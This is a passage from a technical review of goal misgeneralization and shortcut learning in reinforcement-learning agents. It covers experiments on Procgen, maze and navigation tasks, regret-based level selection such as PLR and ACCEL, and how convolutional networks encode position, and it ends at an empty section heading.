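Shortcuts can also arise when the critic learns to estimate future reward. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates this with two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. Both start with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, and in both the correct action is to move right. But one level has a black background and takes a PPO agent 24 steps, while the other has a blue background and takes 50. The agent gets 10 points at the end, so with the discount that Langosco and colleagues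 used in CoinRun, the values of the two starting positions would be 9.76 and 9.51. The agent cannot see at the start how long the level is, so the critic can only get both values right by recognizing the level, and the background colour is an easy way to do that. The actor doesn't need this cue to choose its actions, and the cue doesn't help the critic in a new level.

Raileanu and Fergus found signs of such memorization. When they trained a PPO agent on 200 levels, its value estimate rose almost linearly during a Ninja level, as it would if the network could tell how many steps were left. The value estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise this way.

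Raileanu and Fergus then trained agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of other games. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones, but their value estimates were less accurate. They take this as support for the idea that learning accurate values makes the policy less general when the actor and critic share a network. This result alone is weak support, because extra levels would improve the policy and make values harder to memorize even if neither affected the other.

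A stronger test is to give the actor and critic separate networks. Earlier researchers had found that an actor with its own network learns poorly, because the feedback on its actions is noisy and often absent. Raileanu and Fergus therefore also trained the actor's network to predict the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would normally do. The advantage depends less than the value does on how much of the level is left. Across all 16 Procgen games, their agents scored on average 62% higher than PPO on new levels and 31% higher on training levels. In the four games where they tried it, agents whose actor network predicted the value instead of the advantage did worse on new levels, even with a separate critic. This supports their view that learning to predict values pushes a network towards features of individual levels.

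### Colour against shape

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues removed position as a possible cue by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It seemed to have learned to seek yellow objects rather than lines.

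Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this result. The game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent sees it, which made the line disappear completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. In many of the trials, the agent could therefore see only one object, so it was not choosing between the two.

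Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and objects that were always visible. This cut the computing time for a training run from 40 hours to about 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. The researchers tested each agent on 1,000 new levels for each pair of objects. They also measured how often an agent would step on an invisible object on its way to a line. This happened about 20% of the time, so an agent that reached one object first in 80% of levels already fully preferred it.

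Most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, so agents from the same training procedure had learned different goals.

They propose that this happens because the agents see yellow differently from people. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either grid, and which one it comes to depend on is arbitrary. Against a black background, an agent that uses only the red grid cannot detect a green line, so it goes for the yellow gem.

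To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents with black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured green over red also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, which makes sense if they were not using the red grid. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, so it is a good part of the explanation, but shape must matter to some agents as well. When other agents were trained on a red line, which appears in only one grid, and then offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. The researchers could not explain this split.

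Occasionally, a seed produces an unusual agent. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still solving mazes well. Another did worse than random movement whenever both lines were pure red, green or blue. Testing a handful of seeds would probably miss agents like these.

### Wall colour in simulated houses

Colour can also indicate where an object usually is. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot to find objects such as a bed or a fridge. The houses had three rooms. Living rooms always had blue walls, kitchens red and bedrooms green, and each object was always in the same kind of room. Hoftijzer and colleagues kept the furniture identical in every house so that wall colour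 would be the only relevant change in the tests.

In new houses with the usual colours, the agent found its target 68% of the time. Repainting only the room with the target cut this to 30%. A score that also accounts for how direct the agent's path was, where 1 is the best possible, fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

They then repainted other rooms too, in two ways. In what they call a deceptive change, the colour that used to mark the target's room moved to another room, so an agent looking for a bed might find green walls in the living room. In a nondeceptive change, no room had the old colour. Deceptive changes hurt the agent's performance more, even when the nondeceptive changes involved more rooms, and they also made the agent give up sooner. In one example, an agent that should have been looking for a bedroom went to a green living room and stopped searching when it saw the sofa, without looking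 in the bedroom. When no room was green, it explored much more widely.

Unlike most of the Atari tests, this comparison helps distinguish an agent that is following colour from one that is merely confused by a repainted bedroom. A green room elsewhere in the house should not make a confused agent do worse. The extra failures, and the short, confident searches that accompanied them, suggest that the agent was heading for the colour. Hoftijzer and colleagues created the coincidence deliberately and trained on only 20 houses, so their results show that agents can learn this shortcut, but not how often it would arise by accident.

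### Too many keys

In the game of keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for opening chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, which the agent must first collect from the maze. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key led to a reward. In the test levels there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward for no benefit. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying as icons in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the level trying to reach the icons, leaving chests unopened.

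This is almost the opposite of a positional shortcut, because the cue is a type of object. The agent treats a key as a key wherever it appears, even among the inventory icons in the corner, which are only part of the display. Unlike going to the end of the level to get the coin, collecting keys was never a perfect substitute for the task, since the agent still had to visit chests to earn anything. Langosco and colleagues suggest that one reason the agent learned to pursue keys is that it comes across them more often than rewards. In training, collecting a key was an early, frequent and reliable sign of progress.

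### What a saliency map leaves open

Saliency maps first drew attention to the timer in Sonic and the score in Amidar. But a map alone cannot show that a highlighted feature drives the agent's actions. One common method blurs a small patch of the image and records how much the network's output changes. This shows how sensitive the output is to those pixels, but not what information the network takes from them. Blurring also creates images that the game would never produce, and a network can respond to those in odd ways.

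Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims in 11 papers about what an agent was doing that relied on saliency maps as evidence. Researchers had backed up only three of these claims, or 7%, with further experiments.

Atrey and colleagues then tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall, and the maps highlight it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel wherever it goes. Moving the whole pattern of bricks to the left weakened the highlight, and moving it to the right strengthened it. The highlight also changed when they mirrored the entire scene, including the ball and paddle. Because the highlight depended on where the tunnel was, it was not good evidence that the agent had a general idea of a tunnel.

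In Amidar, by contrast, altering the scores changed how well the agent did, but the maps highlighted the score about as strongly as before, so someone looking only at the maps would not have noticed any difference.

The maps for Pong are hard to reconcile. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes an agent that beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, and not even the ball. The study concluded that the agent had overfitted to that opponent. Delfosse and colleagues' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the agent were watching the right things. Neither set of maps singled out the opponent's paddle as what the agent relied on, and this reliance became clear only in the test with an invisible opponent.

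Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more careful way to use saliency maps. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or a paddle, and track these totals during training. They compute the totals on the same images each time, so any change must come from the network. They also repeat the analysis with several kinds of saliency map, since different methods can give different results for the same agent. To find out whether the agent actually uses what the maps highlight, they test its behaviour, for example by changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout.

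## How often the goal must move before an agent learns to look for it

A designer who suspects a positional shortcut can move the goal in some of the training levels. Early experiments gave no consistent answer about how many levels this takes. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly improved the agent, but in the maze with a growing cheese region, agents relied on location until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this question with two theorems and three maze tasks, in which they controlled how many levels separated the intended goal from a proxy.

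### Levels that separate two goals

The theory measures success by the return, the total discounted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a non-distinguishing level, any policy that is best for the proxy goal also earns the best possible return on the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one such policy falls short of that return by more than a chosen amount $C$, such as 0.9.

Moving the cheese out of its usual corner does not always create a maze where seeking the cheese earns more reward than going to the corner. If walls enclose the cheese, every policy earns zero, so the agent can't learn anything about the goal from that maze.

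A level can also distinguish the goal from one proxy but not from another. In the growing-region maze, placing the cheese two squares from the corner distinguished "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner square", but not from "go to the corner area and take the cheese there".

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ for their share after deployment. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one.

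### What training on a fixed mixture allows

Standard reinforcement learning, including domain randomization, aims for the maximum expected value, the highest average return over the training levels. Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds one whose average return is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the highest.

Suppose 2% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops with an average return within 0.05 of the best. An agent that always goes to the corner is perfect in the other 98% of levels and loses at most the whole return of 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average is therefore at most 0.02 below the best, so training could end with this agent. If 90% of levels after deployment are distinguishing and the agent loses more than 0.9 in each, its average there is more than 0.81 below the best.

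Theorem 1 generalizes this calculation. Whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training average pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls short on the intended goal by more than $\beta C$.

The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. An agent that always goes to the cheese is also within the margin, and so are agents that make some unrelated mistake in a few levels. The network and the learning algorithm determine which of these agents training produces, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave both out of the theory. An experimenter also cannot know $\varepsilon$ in advance, because it is how far from the best average a training run ends. The theorem therefore cannot predict how many distinguishing levels a particular game needs.

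By the same arithmetic, raising $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$ gives only partial protection. If 10% of levels are distinguishing and the margin is 0.05, an agent that lost all the reward in those levels would no longer qualify, but an agent that ignored the cheese in half of them would still qualify.

### What changes when an adversary picks the levels

The alternative is to choose training levels by the agent's regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return in the same level:

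$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. In the mazes, the reward for cheese starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.999 at each step, so cheese 20 steps away is worth about 0.98. If the mouse goes to an empty corner and stays there instead, its regret in that level is about 0.98. It has no regret in levels where the cheese is in the corner.

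In minimax expected regret, a second program, the adversary, chooses the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ that gives the agent the highest average regret, and training looks for the policy with the lowest regret under that choice:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

By Theorem 2, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return after deployment. An agent that sees the whole maze can in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.05 of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most 0.05 on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. The corner agent cannot meet this bound, because the adversary would choose mazes with the cheese far from the corner, where the agent's regret would be close to 1.

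Neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ appears in this guarantee. The designer does not need to know what the proxy is either, since the adversary only has to find levels where the agent does much worse than it could. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every possible mixture must approximately minimize worst-case regret.

The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce distinguishing levels and the reward is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. If the adversary falls short of the highest possible regret, the guarantee weakens by the same amount.

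The agent must also see enough of the level. Suppose two mazes look the same from where the mouse stands, but the cheese is to the left in one and to the right in the other. No policy can be best in both, so some regret always remains, and the adversary may keep choosing these mazes over ones where the agent could still improve. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that this makes learning stall early. They propose a refined objective and an algorithm, ReMiDi, that keeps learning where the standard method stalls.

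Choosing the levels with the lowest return does not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary randomly generated mazes. The agents did badly even with the cheese in its usual place. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because an impossible maze has a regret of zero.

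### Thresholds in three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in mazes of 13 by 13 squares with randomly placed walls. They trained their agents with PPO, using a network similar to the one Langosco and colleagues used. But their agents saw the maze as a stack of grids instead of a coloured picture. One grid marked the walls, another the mouse, and others the objects. Each episode lasted at most 128 steps.

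All three tasks adapt games that Langosco and colleagues had used. One has cheese in a corner (here the top left), and another has keys and chests. In the third, based on the maze with the yellow line and the gem, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and reaching the dish ends the episode even if the cheese is elsewhere. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator.

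| Task | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents did worse on distinguishing levels. They still did well in the usual levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. This points to goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of skill.

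The failures did not come from a shortage of different mazes. Each round of training used 256 new ones, and a run of 200 million steps had about 6,100 rounds, so an agent trained on roughly 1.6 million mazes. If 1% of those were distinguishing, the cheese was away from the corner in about 16,000, yet the agents still had not learned to look for it reliably.

### More levels or more variation

Training an agent on more levels has a different effect from varying the goal's position. Langosco and colleagues list varied training levels as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has only memorized sequences of moves is not skilled enough to pursue the wrong goal in new levels. If the cheese is always in the corner of the maze, new wall layouts teach a mouse to reach the corner by more routes. To change the mouse's goal, the designer has to vary the position of the cheese.

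Longer training gives an agent more experience with rare levels without changing their share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization in the dish task from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agent gradually learned to go for the cheese instead of the dish. The lower the share was below that, the less the extra training helped. This is consistent with Theorem 1 if longer training brings the agent closer to the best average, making $\varepsilon$ smaller.

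How far the cheese moves from the corner could matter as well as how often it moves. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had the cheese within a square region around the corner, and the rest had it exactly in the corner. Domain randomization, which trains on a fixed mixture of levels, did badly at every region size, including the whole maze, so this experiment does not show how far the cheese needs to move under that kind of training.

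### Why 2% was enough in CoinRun

The 2% in CoinRun is not a threshold in the same sense as the maze figures. It was the smallest nonzero share that Langosco and colleagues tried, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, so an even smaller share might have helped. Using 2% also did not eliminate the failure. The measures differed too, since Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured average return.

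The amount of reward at stake does not seem to explain the difference. When the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels, a CoinRun agent that ignores it loses only about 0.9% of the available reward, because it hits so many of the random coins by accident. A mouse heading for the corner crosses roughly a tenth of the open squares, so if the cheese moves in 1% of mazes, a mouse that ignores it also loses about 0.9% of the reward. The CoinRun agent improved greatly with this much reward at stake, but the corner agents still failed.

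Those accidental successes may be part of the reason. The CoinRun agent often touches a moved coin while running right, and so gets the reward when a coin is in view but no end wall is nearby. The mouse gets this kind of evidence much less often.

The skills an agent learns in the usual levels may matter too. In CoinRun, fetching a coin from an unusual place mostly takes the same running and jumping as reaching the end. In the corner task, the mouse gets no practice in the usual levels at travelling to other parts of the maze. In the dish task, the target can be anywhere even in the usual levels, so the agent only has to learn which of two objects to go to. That could be why 1% was enough there, although nobody has tested this explanation separately.

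The training settings also differed. Both groups trained for 200 million steps in the main cheese and coin experiments, but Langosco and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high. Their bonus for varied actions was also ten times as large as in the two cheese tasks. The higher learning rate and larger bonus could both have helped the CoinRun agent move away from an early habit.

The threshold also depends on how easily the network can detect the cue. In the main dish experiment, the researchers marked the dish's position with six identical grids and the cheese's with only one, to make the dish easier to learn. With one grid for each object, domain randomization was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare, but it failed more often when the researchers added more grids for the dish. The 1% threshold is therefore partly a result of how they presented the dish.

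Brown and Young found related effects with colours and shapes. Their agents tended to generalize more by shape than by colour. When the goals in two successive training stages shared a feature, the agents valued the later goal's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. An established cue can thus hinder learning about another. If the same is true of locations, an agent that learns early to go to the corner might later need more training with the cheese moved elsewhere, but Brown and Young did not vary the goal's position.

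### Finding and copying the rare levels

The right share depends on many details, so a training method that finds the informative levels automatically would help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods designed to do this by approximating minimax expected regret.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. It alternates between training the agent on these levels and drawing new ones from the usual training distribution to estimate the agent's regret in them. Levels with high regret stay in the collection and the others drop out. Once a mouse reliably goes to the corner, its regret is almost zero in the usual mazes but high in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so PLR keeps that maze and trains the mouse on it repeatedly.

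ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", also makes altered copies of the levels in its collection. In the main experiments, it made each copy by applying 12 small random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. None of these edits moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make more versions of a rare distinguishing maze but could not turn an ordinary maze into one.

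Both methods need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimates. The practical one takes the highest return the agent has achieved in the level and subtracts its current average. The exact one uses a program that solves the maze, but writing such a program is rarely possible outside simple games. In the keys and chests task, the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects.

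In the corner task, when 1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization failed but every combination of method and regret estimate worked. Some combinations worked with fewer such levels. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. At that share, the generator would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing mazes during a full run of one of the cheese tasks. ACCEL could fill its collection with variants of the ones it found, while PLR could only replay them.

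ACCEL also worked with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution when the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese. But the designer had then supplied the missing variation through the editing rule. The adversary can choose only among changes that someone has made possible. With a fixed set of recorded robot demonstrations, for example, it could repeat some demonstrations more often but could not move an object.

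The extra search roughly doubled the training time in the cheese tasks, from 40 to 80 minutes on one graphics processor, and it did not always produce a fully robust agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training setup in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Better methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels helped the agents succeed with more positions, but some agents still did badly with certain positions.

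### When the regret estimate is wrong

ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the keys and chests task when it used the practical estimate of regret. The distinguishing levels in that task have only three chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return by chance. If the agent's best attempt was poor, the estimate puts the best possible return too low and the regret looks small, so the adversary selects too few of the levels the agent most needs. This hurt ACCEL more than PLR, probably because ACCEL's edits gave it more freedom to follow a misleading estimate.

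The same weakness could matter for positional shortcuts. If a mouse never reached the moved cheese in a maze, its highest return there would be zero, and so would its estimated regret. The estimate would be above zero only if the mouse sometimes found the cheese, for example by wandering into it early in training.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar difficulty in small mazes with a key and a locked door. In most randomly generated mazes the agent could ignore both, but in a few the door blocked the only route to the goal. PLR did extremely poorly in this setting with either of two common regret estimates. One resembles the practical estimate above and needs at least one successful attempt. The other gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than expected, but the agent usually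 does worse than expected on difficult levels.

Their replacement, maximised negative advantage, uses the critic's predictions along the agent's path. If the environment is deterministic and the critic's value function $V$ is accurate, then

$$\text{regret} \ge \max_t \Big[\gamma^t V(s_t) + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k\Big] - V(s_0),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation after $t$ steps, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the agent reaches a point from which it can expect more than it expected at the start, then a better policy could have gone there deliberately. The full method averages estimates of this kind over the whole path. With it, PLR became the best of the existing methods in the key-and-door mazes.

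Methods that rely on a random generator to produce useful levels performed worse as the mazes grew from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Mead and colleagues also trained a generator, DEGen, that builds each maze as the agent explores it. It performed much better in the larger mazes but took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL.

Mead and colleagues tested whether agents could solve difficult mazes, not whether they pursued a proxy goal. Their estimate might help detect proxy goals, because a mouse that arrives at an empty corner does worse than a critic trained on mazes with cheese in the corner would predict. But to keep impossible mazes out of training, the estimate assigns zero to any level the agent has never solved. A maze in which the mouse always goes to the corner and never reaches the cheese would therefore score zero.

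## Why neural networks pick up position easily

If the cheese is always in the same corner during training, the agent may learn to go to the cheese or to the corner, depending on its network and how it learns. Researchers have run experiments on agents to test some explanations for why they learn to go to the corner. Other explanations come from image classification, where a network labels pictures and takes no actions.

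### How a convolutional network detects position

A convolutional layer can detect where something is in an image, even though it applies the same filter everywhere, because of the image's borders. A 3 by 3 filter centred on a border pixel extends beyond the image, and most networks fill in the missing pixels with zeros, which is called zero padding.

A 3×3 filter of ones adds up the pixels it covers. If every pixel in an image has the value 1, the filter outputs 9 in the interior. At an edge, three of the nine pixels are zero padding, so it outputs 6. At a corner, five are padding, so it outputs 4. The output therefore distinguishes corners, edges and interior even though the image is uniform.

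Applying the filter again carries this information inwards. The result is now 81 at pixels far from the border, 72 at one pixel in from an edge, and 64 at one pixel diagonally in from a corner. Each further layer extends the effect by another pixel, and layers that shrink the image extend it faster. This filter gives the same values on the left and right sides, but a lopsided filter can give different ones. For example, a filter that copies the pixel to its left gives 0 in the leftmost column and 1 everywhere else.

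In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) looked for position information in two networks trained to classify photographs, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They froze the networks and trained a small extra layer to turn the channels into a map that changed steadily from left to right. The target map was the same for every photograph, so the picture's content didn't help predict it. The rank correlation between the layer's output and the target, where 1 is perfect, was 0.012 for the layer alone, 0.742 with VGG16 and 0.933 with ResNet-152. With the networks, the layer scored even higher on plain white images. In VGG16, the score rose from 0.101 using only the first block of layers to 0.657 using only the last.

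Removing the padding from VGG16 cut its score from 0.742 to 0.381. Part of that drop may come from disrupting the network, since VGG16 had learned its weights with padding. But adding padding to the extra layer by itself raised its score from 0.012 to 0.274, which is more direct evidence that padding supplies position information.

A network can contain information about position without using it. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested whether networks use position by training them to tell pictures with red to the left of green from pictures with the colours reversed. In the training pictures, one class was always at the top and the other at the bottom. A network with zero padding classified 99.8% of new pictures correctly when they followed this arrangement, but only 8.4% when the two classes swapped places. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the network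 had mostly learned to classify by height instead of by the order of the colours.

Kayhan and van Gemert found that networks without padding also exploited location, whereas Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that a network cannot encode position without padding. Both may be right about different cases. On a blank image, a network without padding gives the same value everywhere. But when an object lies at the left border, a filter's right-hand weights never pass over it, so the network can respond to it differently than to the same object in the middle of the image.

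### What flattening adds

After the last convolutional layer, game-playing networks usually flatten the channels into one list of numbers and feed it to a dense layer, which has a separate weight for every number in the list. As *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) explains, shifting the image moves its values to other places in the list, where they are multiplied by different weights, so the output generally changes.

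In the IMPALA network, a common choice for Procgen, the list has 2,048 entries (32 channels of 8 by 8 values). Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Impoola* that the dense layer after the list holds about 84% of the network's weights.

Suppose one channel detected cheese and was zero everywhere else. The dense layer would use different weights for cheese in the top right and cheese in the bottom left. If the cheese was always in the top right during training, the weights for other positions would never change, because the training update for a weight is zero whenever its input is zero. Real channels are less tidy, but the example shows how a network could detect the moved cheese and still not act on it.

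Trumpp and colleagues tested how flattening affects agents. A programming mistake had removed most of the dense layer from one of their networks, and the agent still played well. They then replaced flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its average. Across the 16 Procgen games, their largest pooled network scored 17% higher than IMPALA on new levels, with 35% fewer weights. Pooling made the networks less sensitive to shifts of the image, and it helped most in games where the view does not follow the player.

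That pattern fits the positional explanation, but pooling also makes the network much smaller, which could help for other reasons. The experiment used ordinary new levels rather than levels with the goal moved, so it does not measure positional shortcuts directly.

The view in CoinRun follows the player, so a given place in the level appears at different places on the screen. The maze agent, by contrast, sees the whole maze, and the maze's top right corner is always towards the top right of the picture. Padding and flattening therefore explain why the maze agent goes to the corner better than they explain why the CoinRun agent runs right.

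Information about position can survive pooling. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) put a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a pooled network to name the cell. It was always right, even with 49 cells. Different channels can respond to different places, and a channel's average still shows whether it responded. Shuffling the order of the channels after pooling reduced accuracy with 49 cells to 21.4%. These networks were trained to report location, so the result does not show that a game-playing agent would preserve it.

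### Predictive cues and available cues

An agent can detect position without preferring it to the goal. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue that could explain a preference. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right answer in training, and availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input.

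Researchers created data with two cues and separately varied how well each cue predicted the class and how easily a network could extract it (its availability). In one experiment, the core cue indicated the right class 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the less predictive cue. This bias grew with the number of layers, and linear networks had little of it.

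Hermann and colleagues also derive how the two properties trade off in a wide network with one hidden layer. Let $a_i$ be the strength of cue $i$ in the input, and let $\mu_i$ be a number that increases with its predictivity. Under several approximations, the network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$, and one of 85% to $\mu = 1.04$. By this rule, the less predictive cue wins once it is about 1.24 times as strong as the more predictive one.

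Larger visual cues can be easier for a network to pick up. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. This may be relevant to CoinRun, where the end wall is much larger than the coin. But the shapes were in random places, so the experiment did not test position as a cue.

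The closest test on agents is the dish task from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Extra grids made the dish more available, and the agents became more likely to go to it. But this task also tested an object rather than a fixed place.

A shortcut's predictiveness and its availability are also harder to separate in practice than in artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the correct label. A network may therefore favor a corner that always contains the cheese both because the corner is perfectly predictive and because that makes it faster to learn.

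### Simple features first

Networks also tend to favour simple features, which is one form of availability. A feature is simple in this sense if it can be read from a weighted sum of the network's inputs or internal values. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which two features predicted the label equally well, and the trained network typically represented the one that had been easier to read this way before training. In some cases, networks relied on a simple feature even though a more complicated one predicted the label better.

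A feature that a network learns early can be hard to displace. In classification, once a network has reduced its training error using one feature, little error remains to drive it to learn another. Similarly, an agent that already earns nearly all the available reward by going to the corner would gain little from learning to recognize cheese.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn proxy goals partly because those goals are simple, but they did not measure how simple "right" or "the corner" was for their networks. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* takes the idea of availability from image classification and applies it to backgrounds in robot demonstrations. Its experiments test a remedy for policies trained by imitation learning, not whether availability caused the shortcut.

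### Going right without recognizing anything

Unlike an image classifier, an agent can output directions, which gives it another way to learn a preference for one. The actor gives each action a probability, and its last layer usually includes a bias for each action, an adjustable number that raises or lowers this probability whatever is on the screen. A preference for moving right could be stored largely in these biases.

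The simplest reinforcement learning methods of this kind make the actions in a rewarded episode more likely. For the bias of the action "right", the change after an episode with total reward $G$ is proportional to

$$G\Big(n_{\text{right}} - \sum_t p_t\Big),$$

where $n_{\text{right}}$ is how often the agent moved right and $p_t$ is the probability it gave that move at step $t$. The bias rises if the agent moved right more often than expected in an episode that earned a reward. An untrained CoinRun agent acts more or less at random and reaches the coin only if it happens to drift to the right, so its first successes will usually push the bias up. PPO is more elaborate, but it also reinforces actions that turn out better than expected.

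Recognizing the coin takes longer to learn and is less useful at first, because the coin is off screen for much of the level. Even an agent that pursued only coins would need a rule for where to go until one appeared.

This account fits the actor's behaviour at the permeable wall, where it kept going right although the critic valued the wall itself. Testing the account would require tracking the bias early in training or changing which directions lead to the first rewards, and Langosco and colleagues did neither. The account also cannot explain the mouse's behaviour in the maze, where always going right would get it stuck.

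### When behaviour makes location reliable

The agent's own behaviour can also create a positional shortcut that the designer did not put into the levels. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and demonstrates it. In one of the paper's gridworlds, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must go to the goal of the same colour. It has a memory, so it can keep track of the signal. But once it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it can choose the correct goal from its location alone.

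To break this link, Suau and colleagues added ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other. PPO agents at first improved both with and without the ice. As they settled into fixed routes, their performance on the ice fell, which suggests that they used the signal at first and later stopped.

PPO learns only from recent behaviour, so once the agent has fixed routes, its training data contain almost nothing but those routes. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, kept doing well when the store held 100,000 steps, but it too got worse on the ice when the store held only the latest 10,000.

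*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) quantifies this feedback in a corridor where the agent has to fetch a key before opening a door. An agent that moves at random has the key 83.2% of the time when it is next to the door. For an agent that chooses the best move 90% of the time, the figure is 99.9%. As the agent improves, being near the door becomes an almost perfect sign of having the key, and an agent that relies on this sign fails if it starts there without the key.

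Training on the advantage of each action can partly correct for this. If the agent's estimate of its expected reward depends only on location, then for the 90% agent, trying the door has an advantage of 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it. The rare mistake therefore affects learning much more than the routine success. Agents trained on advantages coped with the unusual start, unlike agents trained on the raw values of actions.

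However, most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of data, and Suau found that this removed the benefit. The rescaling may be why PPO did badly in the earlier study. All these experiments used gridworlds designed to produce the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

The same feedback could strengthen a shortcut that began with the design of the levels, though neither study tested this. A mouse that heads straight for the corner rarely finds cheese anywhere else, so it rarely gets the reward that would teach it to look.

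### Evidence against a general preference for position

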